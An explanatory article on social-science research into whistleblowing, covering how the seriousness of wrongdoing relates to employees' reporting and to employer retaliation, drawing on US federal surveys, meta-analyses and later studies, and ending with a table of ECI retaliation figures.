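# How the Severity of Wrongdoing Affects Whistleblowing and Retaliation

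## What counts as whistleblowing, and how are seriousness and retaliation measured?

Whistleblowing is the reporting of wrongdoing in an organization by a current or former member. Social scientists began to study it systematically around 1980, when most writing on the subject was journalism and legal commentary on famous cases. They wanted to know why some people who see wrongdoing at work report it while others keep quiet, and why some employers punish those who report. Severity may explain both, since a grave offence gives witnesses more reason to report it and gives the people responsible more to lose from a report. Employees of AI companies who believe that their employer is creating a catastrophic risk now face the same choice of whether to report, over harms much larger than those in the classic surveys.

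Researchers have not always defined whistleblowing, seriousness and retaliation in the same way, and their findings depend a good deal on those definitions.

### The definition

Most researchers now use the definition that American management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli gave in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985). They define whistleblowing as when a current or former member of an organization discloses illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under its control to someone who may be able to act.

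Some earlier writers counted only people who reported outside the organization, to a regulator or a newspaper. Near and Miceli also count internal reporting, partly because a complaint to anyone who could act on it already challenges management's authority, and partly because researchers have to study both kinds of reporting to find out whether they differ. They include anonymous reporters and people whose job is to report, such as internal auditors, who can face unofficial pressure to stay silent despite their official duty to speak. Their example is a Defense Department auditor who said he was transferred against his will after reporting overpriced aircraft parts. They exclude people with the authority to stop the practice themselves.

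"Illegitimate" is the least precise word in the definition. Near and Miceli take it from the sociologist Max Weber, who held that an organization's authority to do something depends on its members and society accepting that authority. For example, some firms once required employees to buy the firm's products, but the practice lost its legitimacy when employees refused. An act can therefore be wrongful without breaking a law, and the observer judges whether it is. Someone who only suggests a better way to do something acceptable is not a whistleblower.

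The definition sets no minimum severity. A clerk who reports a colleague's padded expenses and an engineer who reports a cracked reactor vessel both count as whistleblowers, so researchers can study whether severity affects whistleblowing and retaliation.

### Four decisions

Near and Miceli describe whistleblowing as a process of four decisions. The observer makes the first two. An observer is a member of the organization who believes they have seen wrongdoing, whether or not they report it.

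The observer first decides whether the activity is wrong. People are more likely to conclude that it is when it conflicts with their own values or the organization's stated standards, and when the evidence is clear. The observer then decides whether to report it. Perceived seriousness, which is how grave the observer judges the wrongdoing to be, is one of many influences on this decision. Others include knowing where to complain, having another job to go to, having family or friends who will help, and seeing no other way to stop the practice. Near and Miceli particularly emphasize efficacy, the observer's belief that reporting will stop the wrongdoing. They suggest that it may be a precondition, because an observer who is sure that nothing will change has no reason to weigh the risk of punishment.

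After someone reports an activity, the organization's leaders decide whether to stop it. This depends on whether they have another way of operating and on the consequences of doing nothing. They also decide whether to retaliate, which means harming the person for reporting, through anything from exclusion and poor appraisals to dismissal. Near and Miceli expect more retaliation when the person is easy to replace and when the organization depends on the activity. They also acknowledge that leaders may sincerely think a charge frivolous, so punishment by an employer does not prove that the charge was true.

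The sequence can repeat. An employee whose supervisor ignores a complaint may then report the problem to a regulator, and one who suffers retaliation may report that as a separate wrong.

Researchers can measure retaliation only against people who chose to report, because the organization responds after that choice. If the observers who expected the worst punishment stayed silent, the punishment that reporters suffered understates the risk those observers would have faced.

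### The rates

An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose that 500 employees observe minor wrongdoing and another 500 observe serious wrongdoing.

| Invented figures | Minor wrongdoing | Serious wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| Observers | 500 | 500 |
| Reporters | 150 | 300 |
| Reporters who suffer retaliation | 30 | 90 |
| Reporting rate (reporters ÷ observers) | 30% | 60% |
| Retaliation rate among all reporters | 20% | 30% |
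| Reporters whose identity management learns | 75 | 225 |
| Retaliation rate among identified reporters | 40% | 40% |

The reporting rate doubles with severity, and the retaliation rate among reporters rises by half. The share of all observers who are punished triples, from 6% to 18%, because it depends on both the observers' decisions to report and the employer's decisions to retaliate.

The last two rows matter because an employer can hardly punish a reporter whose name it does not know, so many surveys ask only identified reporters about retaliation. In this example, severity makes retaliation more common among all reporters but has no effect among identified ones. Both findings are correct, because severity makes reporters more likely to be identified but does not change their risk of retaliation once they are. Interpreting a retaliation rate therefore requires knowing which reporters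 it covers.

### The federal surveys

Much of the large-sample evidence comes from one series of surveys by the US Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), an agency that hears federal employees' appeals and monitors the civil service. Congress had outlawed reprisals against federal whistleblowers in 1978, and the Board wanted to know whether the law was working. *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (MSPB, 1984) describes the design. In December 1980 staff mailed a questionnaire to the homes of about 13,000 randomly chosen employees of 15 departments and agencies, and 8,592 replied (about 66%). A shorter version in 1983 went to the whole executive branch, apart from the FBI, the intelligence agencies and a few semi-independent bodies, and brought 4,897 replies. Later surveys had 13,432 respondents in 1992 and about 42,000 in 2010. *Blowing The Whistle* (MSPB, 2011) presents the results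 of those two surveys side by side.

The core questions stayed much the same. Respondents said whether they had, in the past twelve months, personally observed or obtained direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity involving their agency. In the 1980s versions, the Board told them not to count rumours or newspaper stories. Those who answered yes picked one activity from a list and estimated its cost and frequency. They also said whether they had reported it, whether anyone had identified them as the source, and what happened to them afterwards.

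A major strength of this design is that it includes people who saw wrongdoing but did not report it, which makes it possible to calculate a reporting rate. The samples are also random and the replies anonymous. Miceli and Near reused the 1980, 1983 and 1992 data in many of their papers.

Comparing results between years is risky because the survey method changed. In 1980 respondents went through ten kinds of wrongdoing one by one, while in 1983 they first answered a single yes-or-no question. The share who had observed something fell from 45% to 25% in the 14 agencies common to both surveys. The Merit Systems Protection Board thought it unlikely that changes in method alone explained so large a drop. That may be right, but the 1983 forms also went to people's offices instead of their homes, which probably made respondents less candid.

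The meaning of "report" also changed between surveys. In 1983 the Board told respondents that talking to family, or mentioning the matter informally to co-workers, was not a report, and about 30% of observers said they had reported. In 2010 the survey included family, friends and co-workers among the people one might have "reported" to, and only 35% of observers said they had not reported. These figures don't show that reporting doubled, because telling a spouse is not whistleblowing on Near and Miceli's definition, since a spouse can seldom do anything about the wrongdoing. In 2010, 33% of observers had told their immediate supervisor.

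The surveys also yield few cases of retaliation. Of the roughly 42,000 respondents in 2010, about 11% had observed wrongdoing, and only around 400 said they had personally experienced reprisal or a threat of it in the past year. The surveys are least able to count firing, the worst form of retaliation, because people whom an agency had fired were no longer federal employees and fell outside the sample unless they had won their jobs back or found new federal ones.

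### Seriousness and its stand-ins

Perceived seriousness is the observer's own judgment, and the 1980 and 1983 questionnaires had no scale for recording it. The closest item was one of the listed reasons for not reporting, which in 1983 was that the activity was not serious enough, and only people who had stayed silent were asked that question. In 1983 the Board also asked respondents to describe the most serious problem they knew of (in 1980, the most serious or the one that had affected them most). The data therefore include minor incidents mainly from people who had seen nothing worse.

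Researchers have had to rely on stand-ins, and each one measures something slightly different.

The type of wrongdoing is the easiest measure of seriousness to record, but one category can cover both minor and serious cases. In 2010, 39% of observers chose "waste caused by a badly managed program" as the most serious thing they had seen, which could mean anything from a disorganized filing project to a failed procurement. The same year, 4.6% chose tolerating a danger to public health or safety, the category closest to catastrophe. That is roughly 200 of the 42,000 respondents, and those who reported it or suffered for doing so are a subset of that group.

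Dollar value is a less exact measure of seriousness than it looks. The Merit Systems Protection Board asked respondents to choose a bracket, and the top one was more than $100,000, so a $150,000 fraud and a $500 million one count the same. Inflation also changes what the brackets represent. The Board notes that $5,000 in 1992 was worth $7,771 in 2010. In the 2010 survey, 16% of observers said that no dollar value could be placed on what they had seen. A safety hazard that has not yet hurt anyone has no obvious price, so a cost measure may leave out some of the most serious cases.

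Frequency has the opposite fault, because it can rate daily pilfering as more serious than a single explosion. Harm to people is closer to what most of us mean by serious, but it usually becomes known only after the observer has had to decide whether to report. The wrongdoer's rank can also stand in for seriousness, since misconduct by a director may well be graver than the same act by a clerk. But a director also has more power to punish, so if people who report senior staff suffer more, that alone doesn't show whether gravity or power was responsible. The Board did not ask about the wrongdoer's rank in 1980 or 1983.

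Some researchers ask observers directly how serious the wrongdoing was, but hindsight can distort the answers. In the invented example, 15 of the 30 people punished for reporting minor wrongdoing might decide, because of what happened to them, that it must have been serious after all. The minor group would then have 135 reporters, of whom 15 (11%) suffered retaliation, and the serious group would have 315, of whom 105 (33%) did. The gap between the groups would grow from 10 percentage points to 22, although nothing in the workplace had changed. Indirect measures such as cost are cruder but harder to distort in this way, so a finding that holds on both kinds of measure deserves more trust than one that holds on only one.

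### Measuring retaliation

The surveys nearly always rely on whistleblowers' own judgment of whether they faced retaliation. They may therefore count a poor appraisal as retaliation when it had nothing to do with the complaint. They may also miss retaliation that the whistleblower doesn't recognize, such as being quietly passed over for a promotion.

US federal law uses different definitions. It protects disclosures of legal violations, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, and it forbids reprisal through personnel actions such as demotions or reassignments. Shunning by colleagues is not a personnel action, but the Board included it in its list of reprisals in 1992 and 2010. The list had nine entries in 1983, when it omitted dismissal, and later grew to fourteen.

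Small changes in wording can change the measured rate of retaliation. In 1992 the Board gave identified reporters a list of consequences to tick. On that list, 12% said they had been threatened with reprisal and 19% said they had suffered it, so at most 31% reported either. When asked separately whether they had experienced reprisal or the threat of it from management in the past year, 37% said yes.

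The choice of denominator changes the retaliation rate much more, and 36%, 15% and 8% can all be presented as the federal rate for 2010. That year, 36% of identified reporters answered yes to the same question. Only 43% of reporters had been identified, so if we assume, as the Board did in 1984, that the rest faced no retaliation, the rate among all reporters was about 15%. The Whistleblowers Blog's *Growing number of federal employees report an increase in discrimination* gives a third figure for 2010, 8.1%, next to 14.3% for the Board's 2016 survey. The 8.1% seems to be the share of all employees who perceived reprisal against whistleblowers, including reprisal against other people.

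### Other kinds of study

Surveys of a single organization, such as a hospital or military base, let researchers ask about each incident in more detail, and everyone in the sample works under the same rules and complaint channels. But because these surveys cover only one organization, researchers can learn little from them about factors that vary between organizations, such as how much an employer depends on the wrongdoing. Near and Miceli add that an organization that volunteers for such a study may not be typical.

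Samples of known whistleblowers, drawn from press reports, court cases or advocacy groups, give the fullest accounts of what happened, including the dismissals that employee surveys miss. Most of the early samples covered people who had gone public. These samples leave out people who saw wrongdoing but did not report it. In the invented example, a researcher who found all 120 punished reporters would see that three quarters of them had reported serious wrongdoing. The researcher could not learn from those 120 that observers were split evenly between minor and serious wrongdoing, or what proportion of each group had reported it.

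Near and Miceli had already noticed that different methods could give conflicting results. Writers who worked from case histories argued that the threat of retaliation keeps people quiet, but two early surveys found no correlation between having suffered retaliation and being willing to report again. The conflict may be smaller than it seems, because only people who had already reported could be asked whether they would do it again, so the surveys left out anyone whom fear had kept from reporting at all.

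In a vignette study, the researcher writes a short story about wrongdoing, varies one detail, such as the sum stolen or whether anyone could get hurt, and randomly assigns participants to the different versions. This is the best way to isolate severity, because nothing else differs between the groups. However, participants only say what they would do, and they risk nothing by saying it. Some of the 2010 federal survey questions were also hypothetical: the Board asked all respondents, including those who had never observed any wrongdoing, what would matter to them if they did.

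Laboratory role-play comes a little closer to actual behaviour. In a 1983 experiment that Near and Miceli describe, Joanne Martin and colleagues had participants play employees whom an employer had treated unfairly. Those told their position was critical to the organization were more inclined to fight back, regardless of how unfair the treatment was, but only by less legitimate means such as work slowdowns. The participants were not risking real jobs, and such an experiment cannot show how real managers treat the people who report them.

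## Are people more likely to report wrongdoing they think is serious?

People are generally more likely to report wrongdoing they think is serious. Reviewers consider severity one of the more consistent predictors of whistleblowing, and the link appears both in surveys of people who saw real wrongdoing and in experiments with imagined cases. It is less clear how much severity matters, because much of the evidence comes from people saying what they would do. Also, employees at one large military base reported safety problems less often than mismanagement, which would be surprising if people simply reported the worst things they saw.

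### Why seriousness should matter

Near and Miceli predicted in 1985 that observers would be more likely to blow the whistle when they can verify what happened, think it clearly wrong, know where to complain, and see it as serious or recurring. They expected seriousness to matter mainly because other people are also more likely to think a serious act deserves attention and change, which makes a report look more likely to work. They also expected few external complaints to concern minor incidents, because the public may not back someone who complains about one.

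Their third proposition is that observers are more likely to report wrongdoing when they think it is important enough to put up with retaliation. Here seriousness encourages reporting by making success more valuable, rather than more likely as in the first proposition.

Both ideas fit expectancy theory, which Near and Miceli borrow from the psychologist Victor Vroom. In this theory, a person's motivation to act depends on how likely each outcome is and how much the person wants or dreads it. Multiplying the two for each outcome and adding the results gives the strength of the motivation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer values stopping a minor fraud at 10 and gives a report a 20% chance of stopping it. The observer also rates the harm of retaliation at 8 and thinks it 50% likely. The sum is 0.2 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = −2, so the observer keeps quiet. If the fraud is serious enough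 that stopping it is worth 20, the sum rises to 0 and the observer is undecided. If its seriousness also raises the chance of success to 40%, the sum rises to 4 and the observer reports it. This example assumes that the risk of retaliation stays the same when the fraud is more serious, which may not be realistic.

There was little direct evidence for any of this at the time. Near and Miceli cite interviews in which executives were more supportive of whistleblowing when the wrongdoing was serious, and a review of workplace communication which concluded that subordinates pass important messages upward more often than unimportant ones. But approving of whistleblowing in an interview is different from deciding, as an employee, whether to report the boss.

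Another problem with the first proposition is that it compares situations in which all four conditions hold with situations in which none does. Its prediction could come true even if seriousness had no effect, as long as good evidence or a known complaint channel had one. To measure the effect of seriousness, researchers have to separate it from the other three conditions.

### The first large test

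*Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985) compared employees who reported wrongdoing with those who observed it but stayed silent. It used questionnaires from nearly 8,600 randomly selected employees of 15 organizations, figures that match the 1980 federal survey. It also used archival data and measures of each organization's climate, aggregated from employees' answers. If about 45% of respondents had observed wrongdoing, as in the 14 agencies that the Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed twice, the comparison rests on slightly fewer than 4,000 people.

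They used a technique called discriminant analysis. It gives each person a score, which is a weighted sum of their characteristics:

D = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Here x₁ might be the strength of the person's evidence, x₂ the seriousness of the wrongdoing, and so on. The procedure chooses the weights that separate the average scores of reporters and silent observers as much as possible, relative to the variation within each group. Characteristics that help tell the groups apart get large weights, and the others get weights near zero.

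Miceli and Near found that observers were more likely to report wrongdoing if they had convincing evidence and if the wrongdoing was serious. Because both factors helped distinguish observers who reported from those who did not, it is less likely that seriousness mattered only because serious cases came with better evidence.

The 1980 survey calls for caution because any measure of seriousness drawn from it has to use stand-ins such as cost and frequency, and expensive, frequent wrongdoing probably also leaves more evidence and has more witnesses. Respondents also described the incident after they had decided what to do about it. Someone who reported a problem, talked to investigators and followed the case may well estimate its cost as higher than a colleague who ignored it.

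*The role of personality in whistleblowing* (Fischer et al., 2024) cites both the 1985 study and Cassematis and Wortley (2013) for the finding that reporting becomes more common as severity rises. Cassematis and Wortley studied the public sector and also found more reporting in organizations whose climate approved of it. They found no effect of age, gender or tenure, according to *Intention without action* (Oelrich, 2021).

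*Making Sense of Whistle-Blowing's Antecedents* (Vadera, Aguilera and Caza, 2009) reviews research on the predictors of whistleblowing. It finds that studies agree about severity, the type of wrongdoing, support from supervisors and the organization's climate, but disagree about gender, age, tenure, attachment to the organization and personal morality.

Lee and colleagues (2004) measured severity more directly than a cost bracket can. They analysed answers from 1,952 women in the federal executive branch who had experienced sexual harassment in the previous two years. Women were more likely to report harassment that was more frequent, lasted longer or involved more than one harasser. The result is plausible, but part of the effect may arise because a woman harassed for a year has many more occasions to report than a woman harassed once.

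Vadera and colleagues also describe a study by Keenan (2000) of managers' willingness to report less serious frauds. Across all levels of management, managers' moral perceptions were associated with a greater likelihood of reporting, but among middle managers the association was negative. Keenan's result concerns a person's moral outlook, so it doesn't contradict the finding on severity. It does suggest that people who judge an act harshly may not always be the ones who report it.

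### What the federal reporting rates can show

Severity seems to increase reporting, so reporting rates might rise when wrongdoing gets worse. The Merit Systems Protection Board's figures for 1992 and 2010 appear to offer a test of this. Observers could select every recipient of their report.

| Whom observers told | 1992 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| No one ("I did not report the activity") | 39.8% | 35.0% |
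| Family member or friend | 26.6% | 20.5% |
| Co-worker | 37.1% | 35.9% |
| Immediate supervisor | 35.9% | 33.4% |
| Higher-level supervisor | 20.2% | 19.9% |
| Agency inspector general | 5.6% | 5.1% |
| Member of Congress or staff | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| News media | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Between the two surveys, the share of observers who estimated that the wrongdoing cost more than $100,000 rose from 23% to 35%. The share who told a supervisor stayed about the same or fell slightly. This looks like evidence that severity doesn't affect whether people report wrongdoing.

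Comparing overall reporting rates from different years is too weak a test to settle the question in either direction. Suppose observers of wrongdoing in the top bracket were 20 percentage points more likely than everyone else to tell a supervisor, which would be a large effect. An extra 12% of observers in that bracket would then raise the overall rate by only 0.12 × 20 = 2.4 points. That is about the size of the fall in the table, and the Board puts the margin of error for this part of its data at up to 5 points. Inflation also accounts for some of the rise in cost. A better test would compare observers of minor and serious wrongdoing within the same survey.

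The figures are also a poor test of Near and Miceli's idea that external complaints mostly concern serious matters. In 2010, only 0.6% of observers, fewer than 30 people, had told the news media.

### What people say they would do

When asked directly, people say that seriousness matters most in deciding whether to report wrongdoing. In 2010 the Board asked all its respondents what would be important in deciding whether to report an illegal or wasteful activity. The most common answer was that the activity might endanger lives (97%), followed by a serious cost to the government (92%) and the expectation that someone would correct the problem (90%). Fewer people chose confidentiality (80%) or protection from reprisal (62%), and only 16% chose a cash award. Most respondents (82%) also said it would matter that the activity was a serious ethical violation, even if it cost little.

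Another question in the same survey listed worries that might affect the decision to report. The most common was not having enough proof (74%), followed by the worries that the matter might not be serious enough and that it might not amount to fraud, waste, abuse, unlawful behaviour or a danger (58% each). Fewer respondents (37%) worried about being suspended, demoted or fired.

Many employees appear to consider whether a problem is serious enough to justify a report. The Board took this as a reason for managers to say clearly that they want to hear about minor wrongdoing too.

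These percentages don't show how people would choose when the considerations conflict. Respondents rated each one separately, so a person could call both human lives and protection from reprisal important without saying which would matter more. Some may also have overstated their concern for saving lives, since it is easy to claim in a survey and would be a bit embarrassing to deny.

Experiments are better designed but share the second problem. Vadera and colleagues cite one, Wise (1995), in which students who perceived more harm in a case were more willing to report it.

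### Why intention and action come apart

*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) is the best-known attempt to compare intended and actual whistleblowing. It is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies into a single estimate for each relationship, and it covers 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

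"Whistleblowing in Organizations: An Examination of Correlates of Whistleblowing Intentions, Actions, and Retaliation" found that characteristics of the person, the setting and the wrongdoing all correlated more strongly with the intention to report than with actual reporting. So studies that ask people about imagined cases tend to make seriousness look more closely related to whistleblowing than studies of people who faced real ones.

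One reason to expect such a gap is that vignettes isolate severity. Workplace cases may vary less in seriousness, and they also differ in evidence, culprit and timing, both of which weaken the correlation. Surveys that ask one person for both reasons and intention in one sitting can also inflate the relationship, as Vadera and colleagues warn, because people like their answers to be consistent and to sound good.

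Part of the gap may come from how studies measure reporting. They usually measure intention on a scale but record action as yes or no. Suppose that seriousness has a correlation of 0.40 with people's underlying inclination to report, and that both variables are normally distributed. If the researcher knows only whether each person reported, and 30% did, the measured correlation drops to about 0.30. Seriousness matters as much as before, but the yes-or-no record captures less detail about people's inclination to report.

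The 2005 analysis also has limits. It used 193 correlations from 26 samples, or about seven per sample, spread over many predictors, so the estimate for any one predictor may rest on only a handful of studies. Oelrich adds that Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran could not find data on several variables for both intention and action, and that the underlying studies had different designs. Differences between the results of the intention and action studies might therefore come from something other than the difference between intending and acting.

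A pooled figure for seriousness could easily hide a split, because the word covers the harm done, the money lost, how often the wrongdoing was repeated and the breach of principle, and these may not have the same effect. Closeness to the wrongdoer is an example. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran had found, to their surprise, that people were more willing to report a wrongdoer to whom they were close. A later meta-analysis of 22 experiments with 4,316 participants, *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing* (Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis, 2022), separated two kinds of closeness. Friendship or a shared group made people less willing to report (an effect of −0.46 standard deviations), while being near the wrongdoer in the hierarchy made them more willing (0.34).

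### The dispute over whether intentions predict behaviour

Oelrich wanted to compare intention and action within one study. In 2017 the research team surveyed 1,416 employees of companies with at least 100 staff in Germany, Russia and China, and asked whether they had ever suspected a significant economic crime, such as fraud or corruption, at their current company. Almost one in five had, and they said whether they had reported it. The rest imagined discovering such a crime and rated how likely they would be to report it, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Excluding people who didn't answer, the study collected 233 real decisions and 935 hypothetical ones.

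To put the two groups on the same scale, Oelrich scored a real report as 5 and a real silence as 1. The average was 3.35 for the hypothetical decisions and 2.70 for the real ones, which means that about 42% of those who had faced the choice had reported. Oelrich concluded that people say they would report wrongdoing more often than they actually report it.

In both real and hypothetical decisions, fear of retaliation lowered reporting, and compliance measures such as a code of conduct, a compliance officer or training raised it. Seniority, tenure and gender made no significant difference. Oelrich concludes that hypothetical studies are fairly good at identifying which factors matter but poor at measuring how much they matter. In the main analysis, the coefficient for fear of retaliation was −0.32 for real decisions and −0.08 for hypothetical ones, and the coefficient for compliance measures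 was 0.59 for real decisions and 0.30 for hypothetical ones.

This seems to contradict the 2005 meta-analysis. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found weaker relationships with action, whereas Oelrich found stronger ones.

Some of the conflict comes from Oelrich's scoring. Every real decision counts as either 1 or 5, so the real answers vary much more than the hypothetical ones (a standard deviation of 1.98 against 1.14), which alone makes their coefficients bigger. Dividing each coefficient by its group's standard deviation gives nearly the same result for compliance measures, roughly 0.30 for real decisions and 0.26 for hypothetical ones. For fear of retaliation it gives −0.16 and −0.07, so a gap remains. Similarly, when Oelrich checked the results with a method designed for yes-or-no outcomes, the difference for compliance measures disappeared, and the difference for fear was significant in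 one version but not in another.

The safest finding from this study is that people who imagine reporting wrongdoing overestimate their willingness to do it and probably underestimate how much fear will affect them. Oelrich explains this with the psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, in which people's actions differ from their intentions when they misjudge how easy or difficult an action will be.

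Both sets of results could be right. If fear explains more of what people do when the danger is real, then other influences, possibly including seriousness, will correlate less strongly with action. Oelrich's data can't confirm this, because the questionnaire told both groups to think of a "significant" crime so that severity would not differ between them.

Like the federal surveys, Oelrich's survey missed people who had lost their jobs after reporting, because respondents described incidents at their current company. If those people had often reported the most serious wrongdoing, a survey like this would underestimate how often people report serious wrongdoing.

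### When the type of wrongdoing points the other way

Near, Van Scotter, Rehg and colleagues surveyed the employees of a large military base for *Does Type of Wrongdoing Affect the Whistle-Blowing Process?* (2004). Employees who observed mismanagement, sexual harassment or unspecified legal violations were significantly more likely to report it than those who observed stealing, waste, safety problems or discrimination.

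This list does not fit well with the idea that severity drives reporting. Safety problems can kill people, and 97% of federal employees later told the Board that a danger to life would matter to their decision about whether to report. Yet on this base, safety problems were in the less reported group, along with theft and waste.

One explanation is that type is only a rough measure of severity. Suppose people report 70% of serious cases and 20% of minor ones, whatever the type. If 10 out of 100 safety problems are serious, people will report 7 of those and 18 of the minor ones, 25 in all. If 50 out of 100 cases of mismanagement are serious, people will report 35 of those and 10 of the minor ones, 45 in all. Employees would then report mismanagement nearly twice as often as safety problems, even though seriousness affects reporting strongly and equally for both. A military base may well have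 many minor safety problems, such as a missing guardrail or an untested alarm.

The types also differed in other ways. Near, Van Scotter and colleagues found that type was related to the cost of the wrongdoing, to the quality of the evidence and to how comprehensive the retaliation was. A target of sexual harassment has first-hand knowledge of it, and usually has a strong personal interest in ending it. Someone who suspects that a piece of equipment is unsafe may have neither. (On the other hand, targets of discrimination have a personal interest too, and discrimination was among the types that people reported less.)

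Silent observers' reasons for not reporting varied with the type of wrongdoing, but the main one overall was that they thought nothing could be done to rectify the situation. An observer can therefore think a problem extremely serious and still stay silent. This undercuts part of Near and Miceli's 1985 prediction, which assumed that seriousness would make a report look more likely to work. For some kinds of wrongdoing it may not. For example, a dangerous design flaw that would be very expensive to fix could look both more serious and more hopeless than a supervisor's padded expenses.

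The authors concluded that the type of wrongdoing makes a difference and that future research should examine it. *Type of wrongdoing and whistle-blowing* did so in a narrower field, financial fraud, with a sample of management accountants. It also found that the type of wrongdoing affected the likelihood of reporting. Type was related to how serious the accountants thought the issue was, but not to the retaliation that reporters experienced.

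The accountants' results make the military findings easier to interpret. People in the same profession have similar training and largely agree on which frauds are grave, so type and perceived seriousness go together, and type could affect reporting partly through seriousness. On a military base, where wrongdoing includes theft, harassment and faulty equipment, people have no shared scale for comparing the types, so a ranking by type is a much weaker guide to a ranking by severity. The military study does show that severity isn't strong enough to override the other differences between types of wrongdoing, but neither study shows that people ignore severity.

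### How large is the effect beside evidence, role and climate?

The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Vadera and colleagues sort predictors by whether studies agree about them, and studies can agree about a tiny effect. Comparing the effect with other influences on reporting can still give a rough idea of its size.

Evidence probably affects whether people report wrongdoing at least as much as seriousness does. In the 1985 analysis, having evidence was one of the differences between observers who reported wrongdoing and those who stayed silent. In the 2010 federal survey, more people worried about having enough proof (74%) than about whether the matter was serious enough (58%). A digest in The Psychologist of a 2012 paper by Miceli, Near and two colleagues suggests that this is because observers consider how likely a report is to stop the wrongdoing, and think success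 more likely if they have evidence and some leverage. A serious accusation may even need better evidence than a minor one, since the accused has more reason to fight it.

People's roles are also consistently related to whether they report wrongdoing. In 2002 Miceli and Near analysed three sets of data, covering federal employees, internal auditors and women who had experienced harassment. According to Vadera and colleagues, they found that observers who saw reporting as part of their job were more likely to do it, and more likely to think it had been effective. For an internal auditor, reporting a small irregularity is routine. Seriousness probably matters more to people whose jobs don't include reporting, since they need some other reason to get involved.

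Vadera and colleagues cite actual reporting rates for different organizational climates from a 2007 survey by the Ethics Resource Center, a US non-profit. About 39% of employees who observed misconduct reported it in companies with no formal ethics and compliance programme, compared with 71% in companies with comprehensive programmes. The gap was almost the same among companies with strong ethical cultures, where the rate was 35% with little or no programme and 66% with a well-implemented one. Oelrich's results for real decisions are in a similar range. On that five-point scoring, a coefficient of 0.59 means that each additional compliance measure went with a reporting rate about 15 percentage points higher.

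These figures come from surveys, and companies with good ethics programmes no doubt differ from other companies in many ways, so the programmes may explain only part of the difference in reporting. The figures still give a standard of comparison. For seriousness to matter as much as a comprehensive ethics programme seems to, the reporting rate would have to be about 30 percentage points higher for serious wrongdoing than for minor wrongdoing. A gap that wide is plausible between a trivial case and a terrible one of the same type. It is hard to believe across all types, because the military-base employees reported safety problems less often than mismanagement. Seriousness is most likely one of several substantial influences, along with evidence, role and climate, and probably not the dominant one.

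## Do people who report serious wrongdoing suffer more retaliation?

People who report serious wrongdoing probably suffer more retaliation than people who report minor wrongdoing, but the evidence for this is thinner and less consistent than the evidence that seriousness encourages reporting. Some researchers have found a clear link, one team found it only among women, and others found that support from colleagues and managers mattered more than what the person had reported.

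Estimates of how often employers retaliate against people who report wrongdoing range from 8% to 79%. Most of that variation comes from differences in whom the researchers asked and what they counted as retaliation, so comparing rates across studies is a poor way to learn whether more serious wrongdoing leads to more retaliation.

### How often employers punish people who report

The federal surveys best show what usually happens. The 2010 rates of 36% among identified reporters and about 15% among all reporters include threats as well as actual reprisals. The Merit Systems Protection Board also gave identified reporters a list of consequences that separates threats from reprisals and includes milder reactions.

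| What happened to identified reporters | 1992 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.2% | 44.0% |
| Management gave them credit | 9.2% | 7.1% |
| Co-workers were unhappy with them | 18.4% | 17.6% |
| Their supervisor was unhappy with them | 31.2% | 28.6% |
| Someone above their supervisor was unhappy with them | 35.8% | 28.0% |
| They received a threat of reprisal | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| They suffered actual reprisal | 18.7% | 21.6% |

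The most common answer in both years was that nothing had happened. But reporters in 2010 were about three times as likely to suffer reprisal as to get any credit.

Most reprisals fell short of dismissal. Among the roughly 400 people who described a reprisal or threat in 2010, 64% said that co-workers or managers had shunned them, 54% reported verbal harassment or intimidation, and 50% reported a poor appraisal. Only 9% said that their agency had fired them, which is about 3% of all identified reporters (0.09 × 0.36).

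The Board asked agency inspector general offices what they would tell someone they deeply cared about who was considering a disclosure to such an office. Many would encourage it, but most added a warning about the consequences, especially retaliation.

Studies of known whistleblowers find much higher rates of retaliation. The sociologist Joyce Rothschild interviewed about 300 whistleblowers and found that employers had fired 69% of them, including over 80% of those who had reported outside the organization. Both rates are more than 20 times the federal figure of 3%.

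Part of the gap arises because the Board asked about the past twelve months, while a known whistleblower can describe everything that followed the report, which may take years. Civil servants also have more job protection than most American employees. But the main reason is probably selection. Researchers usually find known whistleblowers through lawsuits, journalists and advocacy groups. Employees have good reason to turn to these if they were fired, but not if their supervisor thanked them and fixed the problem.

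A little arithmetic shows how strong the selection would have to be. The odds of dismissal are the number of reporters fired divided by the number not fired, and

odds in the sample = odds among all reporters × s

where s is how many times likelier a fired reporter is than any other reporter to end up in the sample. The odds in Rothschild's interviews are 69/31, or about 2.2. If 3% of all reporters lose their jobs, the odds among them are 3/97, or about 0.03, so s would have to be about 70. If the true figure is 10%, s would only have to be 20. Selection on that scale isn't absurd, because most people who report a problem and keep their jobs never come to a researcher's attention. Still, the true dismissal rate is probably higher than 3%, given how few fired employees the federal surveys can reach.

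Near and Miceli's *Whistle-Blowing* (1996) examined whether most whistleblowers suffer retaliation. Most federal employees who report wrongdoing appear not to, even when their identity is known. Near and Miceli thought that myths on the subject survived partly because scholars in different fields had not combined their findings.

Large surveys of American companies give rates between these extremes, but they vary widely. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), a non-profit to which the Ethics Resource Center belongs, has run such surveys since 1994. Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *ECI Announces Publication of the Global Business Ethics Survey U.S. Trends Report* (2025) has the newest figures, from more than 2,800 employees surveyed in 2023. Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) has the figures for 2013 and 2017, and EBCI Office of Internal Audit and Ethics'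 *Workplace Retaliation* (2022) gives the ECI figure for 2020.

| ECI survey | US employees who said they suffered retaliation for reporting |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 22% |
| 2017 | 44% |
| 2020 | 79% |
| 2023 | 49% |

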